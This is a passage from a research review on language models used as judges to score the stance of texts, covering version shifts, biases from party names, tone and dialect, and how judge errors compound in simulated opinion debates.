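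A newer version of a model may mark higher or lower than the older one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian school essays marked from 0 to 1,000. Three of the newer models marked lower and two marked higher, with average shifts of 19 to 133 points. The largest shift was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, where the newer model marked the same essays 133 points lower on average. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but detecting the smallest took about 100.

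Researchers may not know that a judge has changed. During his month of testing, Vasilyev identified three changes in the chatbot services that left little or no trace in the interface. After one, Mistral's scores moved much further from its earlier ones. Specifying a dated model version reduces this risk but may not remove it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with a dated version of GPT-4o that found a strong effect in May 2026 and none in June. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, but it is a single case.

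### How far rank order survives

Defenders of direct scoring can reply that these changes mostly affect the level of the scores, and that many studies need only their order. Some evidence supports this. In Guo's study, no paper moved from rejection to acceptance with the newer Opus version. On 57 of the papers, the two versions' estimates of where each paper ranks among all submissions had a rank correlation of 0.73, although the share accepted fell by 44 percentage points. In Vasilyev's study, all five chatbot configurations ranked the four administrations in the same order.

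But if the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means the two versions disagree about which of two papers is better in about 23% of pairs, compared with about 11% to 16% for two runs of the same version, which had correlations of 0.87 and 0.94. Correlations were lower for other product lines on a sample of about 24 papers, at 0.44 for two Gemini models and 0.10 for OpenAI's Luna models. Fujinuma's results also show that renumbering a scale can change the order of the texts.

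*LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse* (Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on stance. Three models scored 6,858 quotations from 0 to 100 for whether the author treats Bayesian models as descriptions of the mind or only as useful tools. Switching models is a larger change than rerunning or rewording the prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.80 for single quotations, and the models' estimates for whole articles correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. Among the 859 quotations in the middle bands, however, the intraclass correlation was only 0.14. Part of that drop is arithmetical, because the intraclass correlation falls when texts differ little from one another, but the models still barely distinguished one moderate quotation from another.

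Rank order therefore protects a study that compares authors with clearly different positions, each represented by many texts. It gives much less protection to a ranking of moderates. It also gives none to three common uses of stance scores:

- **Thresholds.** A cut-off such as "above 0.5 counts as support" selects different texts when the level moves.
- **Prevalence.** If scores average 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.2 and follow a bell curve, 60% of texts lie above 0.5. Lowering every score by 0.13, about the size of Sunkavalli's largest shift, cuts that to 34% without changing the order at all.
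- **Change over time.** If the judge changes between two elections, the change in its scores looks like a change in opinion. Scoring all the texts again with one version avoids this.

When the judge model changes version, *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends first testing the new version on a fixed set of texts. If only the overall level of the scores has changed, refitting the calibration map is enough. If the order of the texts has changed, the researcher has to rescore the old texts. If the new judge no longer distinguishes between the texts, the researcher should not use its scores.

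### What would settle the question for stance

A decisive experiment would use several hundred human-rated texts on one target proposition, many of them taking mild positions. The judge would score every text on signed and unsigned scales, with several equivalent prompts and two model versions. The researchers would compare each change with an unchanged repeat, as *Behind Aggregate Scores* recommends, so that they don't mistake run-to-run variation for an effect of the scale or wording.

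If changing the scale or wording moved texts no more than repeating the run did, direct scoring would pass the test. If the shift were larger but similar for all texts with the same score, researchers could correct for it by fitting a conversion to each set-up. If moderate texts changed order much more than they do between runs, no conversion based on the score alone could correct this, and researchers could safely compare only averages over many texts.

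## Do the errors lean in one direction?

Averaging scores over many texts removes random errors, but not errors that push scores towards one side or category. Averages are therefore less trustworthy when judges' errors lean in one direction.

A judge's errors can lean in several ways. It may score every text as slightly too supportive, pull strong positions towards neutral, or score the same words differently depending on who wrote them. Most of the evidence in this section comes from political texts. Some concerns whether a model agrees with a text, or how good an answer is, rather than stance.

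### A shift towards the neutral label

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three models label 280 tweets for their stance on abortion. According to the human labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against, 16.4% were in favour and 16.1% were neither. The models found far less opposition under all four prompts. The table shows the percentage of tweets that they labelled as against:

| Prompt | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
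|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions only | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Added language on safety and fairness | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| Model described as a labelling function | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Brief reasoning before the label | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

All twelve figures are 14 to 43 points too low, so chance is not a plausible explanation even with only 280 tweets. The models put most of the missing opposition under the neutral label, a pattern Kotte calls neutrality bias. He suspects that training models to give socially acceptable answers makes them soften strong positions, but the three models differ in too many ways to test this. The models may also have needed more explicit statements than the human annotators did to assign a side.

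The effect on a study depends on how evenly opinion is divided. Zephyr found about 41% as much opposition as people did. If it had missed the same proportion of supportive tweets, support would have fallen from 16.4% to 6.8%, and opposition's lead would have shrunk from 51 points to 21. Opponents would still outnumber supporters by four to one, but most tweets would appear to take no side. In an evenly divided collection, the same error would leave the average position at the centre and only make opinion look less polarised.

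All three models are small, with about 7 billion parameters, and date from 2023 and 2024, so these error rates shouldn't be applied to current judges. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) tested two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-27B, on the stance of documents towards policy issues. Both reached an F-score of 0.81, compared with 0.47 to 0.65 for Kotte's models on the abortion tweets, though this comparison is only rough because the texts differ.

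The newer results also hint that the model may assign too many stances rather than too few. Average precision, the share of assigned labels that were right, was 77%, while average recall, the share of true cases found, was 88%. When recall is higher than precision for a single label, the model assigns that label more often than people do. But these figures are averages over several issues, so they can't establish this pattern.

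Precision also ranged from 69% on law and order to 85% on environmental protection. *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2025) likewise found that accuracy in classifying political stance varied mainly with the dataset, not the model or prompt. This is another reason to check each proposition separately.

A model can get the total right while mislabelling many individual tweets, as Zephyr did in another of Kotte's tests. It labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, exactly the human figure, but it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The two kinds of error cancelled out in this set, but with the same error rates, Zephyr would label 28% of tweets as hateful in a collection where only 10% were. Mistral and Qwen2.5 greatly overcounted hate speech in the same set, labelling 75.2%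 and 70.6% of the tweets as hateful.

### A judge's opinions and its readings

*LLMs as annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2025) cites earlier studies in which language models tended to express left-of-centre views. A model with this leaning might still score political texts correctly, just as a socialist can correctly place a libertarian's speech on a political scale. To show that the leaning distorts the scores, a researcher has to give the model the same text with only the side, the speaker or the wording changed.

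*PoliticsBench* (2026) chose three judges for their differing politics, with Grok-4.1 furthest right, GPT-4.1 mini furthest left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the centre. On a scale where positive numbers mean left, they gave a clearly left-leaning text an average of 50.1 and a clearly right-leaning one −62.3. A text meant to be balanced averaged 15.5, and the judges' scores for it had a standard deviation of only 1.59.

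The judges may share a lean to the left, or the balanced text may lean slightly left. Scoring a mirrored version, with every point for the left turned into an equal point for the right and vice versa, would help separate these explanations. The mirrored version should score about −15.5 if only the text leans, and about 15.5 again if only the judges do.

In *Templated or fully synthetic?*, Chalkidis (2026) used three models as judges: DeepSeek V4 Pro (China), Mistral Large 3 (EU) and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra (US). They rated how far chatbots' answers on six political topics sided with either of two opposing positions. The judges' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.91 for answers to prompts built from fixed templates and 0.82 for answers to more natural prompts written by a model.

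The judges agreed least on Russia and Ukraine, where alpha was 0.60 and 0.72. Politics may not be the main reason, because alpha falls when texts differ little from one another. In the group with an alpha of 0.60, GPT 5.4 mini's answers about the war leaned towards Ukraine on average in every setting.

DeepSeek disagreed most with the other two judges, but the differences were small. On a scale from −2 to 2, its average scores for GPT 5.4 mini's answers differed from the majority vote by 0.07 across all settings, and by 0.32 at most. On Russia and Ukraine, its scores leaned towards Russia by 0.04, or 1% of the scale. These figures somewhat understate how far it differed from the other judges, because its own vote counts towards the majority.

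*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) also got similar results from two American companies' models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, when it used them as judges to score chatbots' political answers. The main findings held with either judge alone, apart from three exceptions that involved small groups or small effects. The choice of company therefore mattered little here, but this check would not detect a lean that both judges share.

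### Knowing who is speaking

Vallejo Vera and Driggers provide the clearest evidence of directional error, because they varied only the party named. They took 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos and wrote five versions of each. One version named no party, and the others attributed the statement to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party. Two GPT models and two Llama models then labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration.

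Naming the Greens raised the share of positive labels by 13.9 percentage points compared with naming no party, and naming the Social Democrats raised it by 6.7 points. Naming the Freedom Party lowered it by 15.9 points. If the Greens and the Freedom Party published identical manifestos, the share of statements these models labelled positive would therefore be about 30 points higher for the Greens.

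Party names influence people too. In the original experiment by Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, ten human coders labelled the same statements. Naming either of the two extreme parties shifted their labels in the expected direction, but naming the centrist parties did not. With the Social Democrats named, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. People changed similar proportions of their neutral labels in each direction, so their changes would largely cancel out in an average.

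The effect seems to depend on whether the model has a clear expectation about the party. Vallejo Vera and Driggers repeated the test with 200 statements from parliamentary debates and press releases, mostly on less divisive subjects, and found no consistent differences between parties.

Using the party name can help a researcher who wants to know the author's position, provided the model's assumptions about the party are correct. For example, "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" may mean something different when a left-wing party says it than when a right-wing party does. But using the name is a serious problem in a study of whether a party has moderated, because the model may score the party's new text according to its old position.

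The named author also affects a model's own agreement with a text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, which either named no author or attributed the statement to a particular kind of person or model.

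Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.2 points out of 100 compared with naming no author. On international relations, the drop was 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty fell from 85 when the author was "a person" to 0 when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation included the point that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle.

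These results don't show that the models misread the statements' stance. The text supports Taiwan's sovereignty whoever wrote it, and DeepSeek Reasoner may have recognised this both times. A prompt for scoring stance should therefore tell the judge to report the text's position, not whether it agrees with the text.

### Tone mistaken for stance

Some models rely too heavily on a text's emotional tone when they label its stance. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B on three collections of texts. Both models tended to label positive texts as supportive and negative ones as opposed, even when the human labels differed.

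To measure the bias, the researchers calculated recall for each stance label within the positive, neutral and negative texts, and took the standard deviation across the labels. For example, if a model finds 90% of the supportive texts, 60% of the neutral ones and 30% of the opposing ones among the positive texts, the standard deviation is 24.5 points. It would be zero if the model found the same share of each.

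Averaged over the three kinds of tone, the figure was 24 to 29 points for GPT-3.5 and 17 to 23 for Llama 2, both of which are now old models. Warning the models not to rely on sentiment made the figure worse in four of six tests. Adding worked examples to the prompt helped GPT-3.5 on all three collections but made Llama 2 worse on two.

The positive and negative texts in this comparison differ in content as well as tone, so tone may explain only part of the result. Cheerful texts that oppose their target may be harder to interpret, for example because they are sarcastic. A stricter test would be to rewrite each text in a different tone and have people confirm that its stance hadn't changed. The same method could test politeness, with pairs such as "With respect, the railway should not go ahead" and "Scrap this idiotic railway".

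Li and colleagues propose training a small second model to correct the judge's labels, using the text, the label and the judge's explanation as input. The training set includes texts reworded to change the sentiment but keep the stance, and others edited to reverse the stance. They report that this reduces both the influence of tone and the models' bias toward particular people and topics, but the training requires human labels.

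Tone may also distort estimates of how one property of a text affects another. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* compares the ideology labels that experts, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B gave to news articles. Without fine-tuning, the models' labels depended more on the articles' sentiment towards their topic than the experts' labels did. Fine-tuning often reduced the difference.

### Dialect and language

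A judge could also associate a way of writing with a political position. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tweets about Joe Biden, Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. A program sorted the tweets into African American English and Standard American English. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, then labelled each tweet as in favour or against.

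The researchers compared recall between the two dialects:

difference = P(labelled in favour | truly in favour, dialect A) − P(labelled in favour | truly in favour, dialect B)

If a model finds 70% of the supportive tweets in one dialect and 80% in the other, the difference is −0.10. The researchers made the same comparison for opposing tweets and averaged the results over 1,000 samples, each with equal numbers of tweets in each dialect and equal shares of supportive ones.

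The paper's abstract reports significant stereotypes, including a mistaken link between African American English and opposition to Trump, but the results section describes very little dialect bias and only small effects where there were any. The abstract also reports that models wrongly linked simple writing to support for marijuana. As with tone, the comparison uses different texts, so differences in content could hide or mimic an effect of writing style.

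To check whether errors lean by language, a researcher can compare a judge's scores for a text and its translation. The European Parliament speeches on coal subsidies would suit this test because they have official translations. If a judge scored the Polish versions higher than the German versions of the same speeches, differences in opinion couldn't explain the gap, though a few poor translations might.

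### What a mirrored test needs

For a judge that scores from 0 to 1, a text and its mirrored version should have scores that add up to 1. If they don't, and the judge errs by the same amount on both, the lean is

lean = (score of text + score of mirrored text − 1) / 2

Suppose a speech for the railway scores 0.75 and an equally strong speech against it scores 0.35. The lean is 0.05 towards support, and subtracting it from both scores gives 0.70 and 0.30.

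This test can't detect neutrality bias. If people would rate the two speeches 0.9 and 0.1 but the judge gives them 0.7 and 0.3, the scores still add up to 1. Only human ratings of texts with strong positions can reveal the error. Kotte recommends labelling 50 to 100 texts, chosen to include every category, before using a judge on a whole collection. That sample is small, but large enough to detect an error of the size he found. If a judge recognised only 41% of 50 opposing texts, the standard error would be about 7 points.

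A mirrored test also needs a baseline, because ordinary inconsistency can otherwise look like political bias. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots' legal analyses of international conflicts. They wrote 61 scenarios in which one country wrongs another, swapped the two countries, and had a judge rate from 0 to 15 how unevenly each chatbot treated them. Rewording only the opening sentence of a prompt already changed the chatbots' answers substantially. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points for pairs in conflict or political tension and 0.57 for fictional or uncontested pairs.

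The two versions also need equally neutral wording. In Chalkidis's study, neutral template prompts referred to "the Russian invasion and action in Ukraine". GPT 5.4 mini's answers to them leaned towards Ukraine by 0.79 to 1.36 on the scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.02 to 0.26 for the more natural neutral prompts. Anyone using such wording in a stance test could mistake a lean in the text for a lean in the judge, so people should check the pairs first.

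### How well the remedies work

Hiding the speaker removes the effect of the name, which made a difference of about 30 points between the Greens and the Freedom Party. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers told the models to ignore the party, the names still influenced the labels, and the favourable effect of naming a left-wing party grew.

Some judges depend less on names. When Abboud and colleagues hid the countries from their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.97 with the originals, compared with 0.99 when they repeated the scoring with the names visible. Hiding the names lowered the scores for real countries in conflict or tension by only 0.20 points more than the scores for fictional ones. These scores measure uneven treatment rather than stance, but stance researchers can easily run the same test by scoring a sample of texts with and without names. If the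 results differ, they can hide the names throughout, though this won't fully conceal an author whose policies or phrases identify them.

A mixed panel of judges can cancel out leans that differ, but not a lean that all the judges share. Chalkidis's majority vote limited the influence of DeepSeek's small deviations, but discarded the 2% to 3% of answers that had no majority. But the *PoliticsBench* panel still placed the balanced text to the left.

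Researchers can introduce a lean through the examples in the prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested this on a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. The judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points above the human rate when most of the examples were accepted answers, but close to the human rate when most were rejected ones. Adding examples from the other side may therefore not cancel a lean. Stance prompts may behave differently, but it is sensible to include equal numbers of supportive and opposing examples and to check how changing the balance affects the scores.

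When the error differs between groups, each group needs its own correction. Suppose a judge scores one party's texts 0.06 too high and another's 0.04 too low, and the collection has equal numbers of each. A single correction would subtract 0.01 from every score and leave a false gap of 0.10 between the parties. Separate corrections would remove the gap. If people rate 100 texts from each party, and the differences between ratings and scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the corrections add a standard error of about 0.02 to the comparison.

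The judge may also be less reliable for one party than for another. In Vallejo Vera and Driggers' experiment, GPT-4o's agreement with human coders was 0.68 for statements attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 for those attributed to the Freedom Party. Researchers who find such a gap should have people label more texts from the party where the judge does worse.

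## What misread stances do in simulated debates

If a judge scores every speech 0.02 too low and a researcher reports the average once, that average is 0.02 too low, which rarely matters. In some simulated debates, however, the same error enters in every round. A language model writes an artificial participant's opinion, a judge turns the text into a number, and the other participants adjust their own opinions to that number. They then write new texts from their adjusted opinions, and the judge scores those too. How far the error shifts their opinions depends on what pulls them back.

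The evidence in this section concerns stance, not answer quality, but language models wrote most of the texts.

### A town debate that runs on stance scores

In September 2026, Akbar and colleagues tested such a system on the rail-or-roads question. Twenty residents debate it for 20 rounds in a town that the researchers invented so that the models would bring no strong opinion to the debate. A program stores each resident's belief outside the language model, as a number from 0 (keep the roads) to 1 (expand rail). When a resident speaks, the program turns the belief into one of nine phrases, such as "genuinely torn and balanced", and the model writes a comment of one or two sentences. The same model then scores the comment's support for rail on the same 0-to-1 scale, and the other 19 residents all use that score.

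The core of the update rule is

b′ = (1 − h)b + he

where b is the listener's belief, e is the judge's score and h is how far the listener moves. A resident at 0.40 with an h of 0.25 who hears a comment scored 0.80 moves to 0.50. The full rule adds a pull towards the resident's first opinion, b₀:

b′ = b + h(e − b) + r(b₀ − b)

One setting, the prior strength, determines both h and r. It works like the amount of evidence the resident had seen before the debate. According to the paper's formulas, a stubborn resident with a prior strength of 16 soon settles into moving about 5% of the way towards each score and 25% of the way back to its first opinion. A pliable resident with a prior strength of 0.1 moves 29% of the way towards each score and less than 1% of the way back.

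The pull back exists because, in the program, evidence from the debate fades by 30% with each new comment, but the first opinion never fades. Akbar and colleagues prove that without this fading every population ends in consensus. When they switched the fading off for a population with stubborn camps at both extremes, the variance of the final beliefs fell from 0.053 to 0.0001.

### Good scores and a displaced consensus

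The judges tended to give overconfident scores, so the researchers corrected the scores with temperature scaling, which they fitted to one person's labels for 80 comments and tested on 20 more. They then simulated a population of pliable residents whose beliefs averaged 0.50 at the start. Classical theory predicts that such a population will settle near its starting average.

| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Correlation of scores with speakers' beliefs | Final average belief |
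|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.103 | 0.046 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.101 | 0.052 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.081 | 0.033 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

All four populations reached a consensus, but with Llama the residents ended up almost unanimously against rail. Nothing in the debate justified this. A researcher who saw only the final beliefs could easily have reported this result as a finding about how opinions spread.

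The usual checks did not predict the drift. The correlations were all high and nearly equal. The two judges with the lowest calibration error after correction drifted furthest, and Llama had the lowest error before correction as well. Expected calibration error ignores the direction of the gaps, and that direction determines which way the simulated population moves. Twenty comments are also too few to rank the judges reliably.

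Misread stances distorted the values of the results more than their order, as is often the case with stance scores. Akbar and colleagues gave residents seven different prior strengths, then estimated these from how the residents' beliefs moved. The estimates were in the correct order with every model, but they were too low, with a prior strength of 32 estimated at 25 to 30, because exaggerated scores moved listeners further than the speakers' real beliefs would have.

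### Why temperature scaling didn't prevent the drift

Akbar and colleagues compared each speaker's belief with the score that listeners received. The errors differed between companies' models. With the two GPT models, the scores made moderate opinions on both sides look more extreme. With Llama, they made every opinion look somewhat more opposed to rail. With Claude, the scores for opinions in favour of rail were roughly accurate, but a mild 0.35 became 0.24.

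Temperature scaling never moves a score of 0.5 and treats the two sides alike, so it couldn't remove Llama's shift or repair Claude's one-sided error. A further correction with a temperature of 1.86 would bring 0.24 back to 0.35, but it would also lower an accurate 0.65 to 0.58. A correction that includes a shift could remove most of Llama's error, but Claude's would need a curve that treats the two sides differently.

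The GPT populations ended near 0.50 because exaggeration on one side cancelled exaggeration on the other, which requires a balanced start. If exaggeration increases the distance from 0.5 by 10% in every round and the residents adopt what they hear, a population that starts at 0.50 stays there, but one that starts at 0.55 reaches 0.84 after 20 rounds. A judge that passes the test with an evenly divided town could fail with one that leans slightly to one side. Temperature scaling is the right kind of correction for this error, provided the temperature fits the comments in the simulation.

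### An error of 0.02 over 20 rounds

A simpler debate shows how the error builds up. The average belief starts at 0.50, and the judge scores every comment 0.02 too low. Each round, every listener forms a new belief by combining the average score of the comments it heard with its own first opinion. The first opinion has weight a, which is zero for listeners who simply adopt what they hear.

| After round | Listeners adopt what they hear (a = 0) | Weakly anchored listeners (a = 0.2) | Strongly anchored listeners (a = 0.5) |
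|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.480 | 0.484 | 0.490 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.446 | 0.481 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.429 | 0.480 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.421 | 0.480 |

Without an anchor, the average falls by 0.02 every round. With one, it falls until the pull towards the first opinion balances the error, and then stops at a distance of

final shift = error × (1 − a) / a

Random errors do far less harm than one-sided errors. If each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the errors of 20 speakers mostly cancel within a round. After 20 rounds, the average of the unanchored population has typically moved by 0.02, compared with 0.40 for the one-sided error.

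In the town debate, residents update after each of the 19 comments they hear, so errors build up faster than in the table. With pliable residents, a constant error of 0.02 would lower the average from 0.50 to zero in about nine rounds. If every resident had a prior strength of 16, the same error would shift the average by only 0.004. The experiments fit this pattern. In populations that included stubborn camps, individual residents' final beliefs closely matched the theoretical predictions with all four models (R² of 0.93 to 0.99), even though the readings were no better.

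At the start of the debate, reading every comment 0.02 too low has the same effect as making 4% of the speakers opponents of rail who never change their minds, which is less than one person in a town of 20.

Economists have studied a similar contrast between lone learners and groups. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2020) analyses people who learn about a fact partly by watching what others do, but who slightly misjudge how tastes vary in the population and so misread what an action reveals. A lone learner with a small misperception of this kind ends up approximately right, but in a group even an arbitrarily small one can leave everyone certain of the same wrong answer, whatever the truth is. The members come to rely less on their own early information and more on each other's behaviour, which reflects the truth only through other people's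 beliefs.

The people in this model are ideal reasoners, so the theorem doesn't predict what language models will do. But pliable residents are vulnerable for much the same reason, because their initial stances have almost no influence on their later ones. Frick and colleagues also show that when the number of possible answers is finite, learning still succeeds if misperception stays below a threshold, which shrinks as the number of answers grows. A simulation with three stance labels might therefore tolerate small errors that a continuous score would pass on, although Akbar and colleagues' experiments don't test this.

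The formula for the final shift also gives a rough accuracy requirement. To keep the shift below 0.05 when listeners give their first opinion a weight of 0.2, the average error must stay below 0.0125. A test on 20 comments is too small to establish this, because if errors on single comments have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average error has a standard error of 0.022. Reducing that to 0.005 would take about 400 comments.

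### Errors in writing and errors in reading

When a resident with a stored belief of 0.35 sends a comment that scores 0.24, either the model wrote a harsher comment than the belief warranted or the judge scored a mild comment too harshly. Akbar and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the combined error. They also asked every resident in each round to state its position from 0 to 100, and the answers correlated with the stored beliefs at 0.98 to 0.99. The models could therefore report the position they were supposed to express, but this doesn't show that their comments expressed it at the right strength.

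Akbar and colleagues suggest using one model to judge comments written by another. If every judge scored Claude's mildly opposed comments too low, the problem would more likely be Claude's writing than the judging, although the judges could all make the same error. Human ratings would be stronger evidence.

The right remedy depends on whether the drift comes from how the comments are scored or how they are written. A correction fitted to human labels can fix only scoring errors. In a simulation, the program also records what each speaker believed, so one run produces 400 comments with both a belief and a score. That is enough to fit a map from scores back to beliefs without human labels, which would stop the drift whatever its source. But if the writing is at fault, the corrected scores would no longer describe the comments as people read them, and the transcript would look more hostile to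 rail than the scores indicate.

Writing can also drift without any judge. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), each model in a chain of 50 steps worked from the previous model's output. Biases too small to notice in one output often added up over the chain, more so when the instructions were open-ended than when the model only had to rephrase the text. The study measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, not stance, and its models are now old. The result is still a reason to check the writing, because "write a comment from this point of view" is an open-ended instruction.

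### Scoring arguments instead of whole comments

*Belief Engine*, from May 2026, describes a system that never asks for the stance of a whole message. A model splits each message into separate arguments and records whether each one is for or against the proposition and how strong it is. The program then adds the arguments up in log-odds:

L = Σ pᵢ ln(1 + sᵢgᵢ)

S = 2 / (1 + e^−L) − 1

pᵢ is 1 if argument i supports the proposition and −1 if it opposes it, and sᵢ is the argument's strength, from 0 to 1. The weight gᵢ has one value for the arguments an agent starts with (anchoring) and another for those it hears later (uptake). S is the agent's stance, from −1 to 1.

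Suppose an agent has two supporting arguments with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6 and one opposing argument with a strength of 0.7, each with a weight of 0.4. L is 0.278 + 0.215 − 0.247 = 0.246, and the stance is 0.12. If the judge rates the opposing argument 0.5 instead of 0.7, the stance rises only to 0.15. If it mistakes the opposing argument for a supporting one, the stance rises to 0.35. Misreading an argument's direction therefore matters much more than misjudging its strength.

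The system is also better at judging an argument's direction than its strength. In a test on 100 single arguments with known sides, it extracted something from 97 and got the direction right for 94 of those. The strengths that the language model assigned had almost no correlation with people's ratings of argument quality (0.089). A smaller model trained on such ratings reached 0.72, and the system can use it instead. Both figures measure agreement with quality ratings, and an argument that people rate highly won't necessarily change their minds.

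The program limits how errors build up by recalculating the stance from the stored arguments and keeping only one of any two that are nearly identical. In a controlled test, repeating a claim three or five times left the stance unchanged, so a misread argument counts once however often the speakers repeat it. In the town debate, by contrast, every repetition moves the listeners again.

A one-sided error in strength can still accumulate over different arguments. In a balanced debate with 15 arguments on each side, all with a strength of 0.7 and a weight of 0.4, the stance ends at −0.23 instead of 0 if the judge rates every supporting argument 0.1 too weak.

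The developers also checked whether agents' messages expressed the stance the program had set. They fixed the stance at 21 levels on each of 10 propositions, had GPT-4o mini write 630 responses, and had GPT-5.4 mini score them without seeing the intended stance. The average score at each level correlated with the intended stance at 0.959. The fitted line had a slope of 0.928, so strong positions were scored as slightly milder than intended. People didn't rate the responses, and both models come from the same company.

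The slope does no harm in this test because nothing depends on the score. If listeners in a debate adopted such scores for 20 rounds, and the only error was that every stance shrank to 0.928 of its value each round, a stance of 0.80 would end at 0.18. The correlation would be as high in the debate as in the test.

*Belief Engine* also compares its update rule with opinion changes among 2,495 participants in online discussions, who privately stated their opinions before and after. Starting from each person's first opinion, the rule used the arguments that the person had received to predict their final opinion. On the scale from −1 to 1, the typical error was 0.466, about 5% lower than the 0.489 obtained by assuming that nobody changed their mind.

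The gain looks much larger for the 542 people whose opinions moved in the direction of the arguments they had received, where the error fell from 0.718 to 0.395. But the researchers could identify this group only from the final opinions, so the result doesn't show that new changes can be predicted. Another 400 people moved against the arguments, and 1,379 didn't move.

Even if the rule matched the final opinions, it might not have followed the right path to them. In a further analysis, two quite different settings produced the same final stance from the same arguments for 36% of participants, although the stances differed by at least 0.20 along the way. Someone who checks only the final stance could therefore miss reading errors that other settings happen to offset.

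### Simulations that only record the scores

In many simulated debates, agents read each other's posts directly, and the stance scores only track what happens. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses stance labels this way for the posts of 200 simulated Reddit users. The five models tested as judges agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.70 to 0.94. If such a judge misses a tenth of the opposing posts in every round, the measured opposition is a tenth too low, but the users' behavior doesn't change.

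Recording errors can still mislead a researcher about why opinions change. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, a study from June 2026, measured stance without asking a model for a score. They converted each post into an embedding and compared it with the embeddings of two reference texts, one for the proposition and one against:

score = similarity to the supporting text − similarity to the opposing text

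A post with similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.3. To check the method, the researchers rated 100 posts about whether human activities cause climate change. Their ratings correlated moderately with the scores. The method identified strongly supportive posts well but was noisier on sceptical ones. Rewording the reference texts mostly changed only the scale of the scores.

Probine and colleagues then looked for the factors that best explained how the scores changed in networks of 30 agents. The most important was a pull on all agents towards the same opinion, which depended on the model and topic. Accounting for this pull reduced the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. They caution that the pull may partly reflect the way they measured stance.

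Noise alone can create a pull of this kind. Suppose agents never change their opinions, which have a standard deviation of 0.3, and each score adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The best line for predicting an agent's next score from its current one would have a slope of only 0.69, and the 0.31 shortfall from a slope of 1 would look like a pull towards the average. Such noise can explain only part of the result, because the average also shifted here and noise can't cause that. The starting scores may also contribute. Until an agent has posted, the program scores its instructions, so any difference in how the method handles instructions and posts would look like a change of opinion.

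Agents also drift when no judge scores their texts. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had ten agents discuss subsidies for electric vehicles over 20 rounds. After each round, every agent rated six statements from 1 to 7. Three favoured subsidies and three opposed them, so an agent that agreed equally with all six scored zero. The ratings never determined who heard whom.

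Agents assigned firm positions on opposite sides all kept their side for 20 rounds without discussion, in each of the five models tested. With discussion, GPT-4.1's agents stayed in two separate camps, while only 60% of Claude Opus 5's agents were still on their original side at the end. Some models' agents are evidently more easily swayed by other agents' arguments, and a better judge wouldn't change that.

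Repeating the survey without any discussion also changed the agents' opinions when their assigned positions were more mixed. The standard deviation of those opinions rose from 0.47 to 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and fell to 0.14 for Claude Opus 5. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues therefore compare each debate with a run in which the agents don't communicate.

A system that feeds scores back needs a different control run, in which the program gives listeners the speakers' stored beliefs instead of the judge's scores. If the average stays at 0.50 in that run but falls when listeners receive the scores, the writing or reading of the comments caused the fall. If it falls in both runs, the cause is the update rule or the starting beliefs.

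## Does agreement show that a score is valid?

Researchers usually defend published stance scores by reporting agreement, either among several LLM judges or between a judge and a few people. Agreement among judges is weaker evidence of validity, because judges that make the same mistakes can agree as closely as judges that read the texts correctly. Agreement with people is stronger evidence, but how strong depends on which texts the people rated and how well they agreed with one another.

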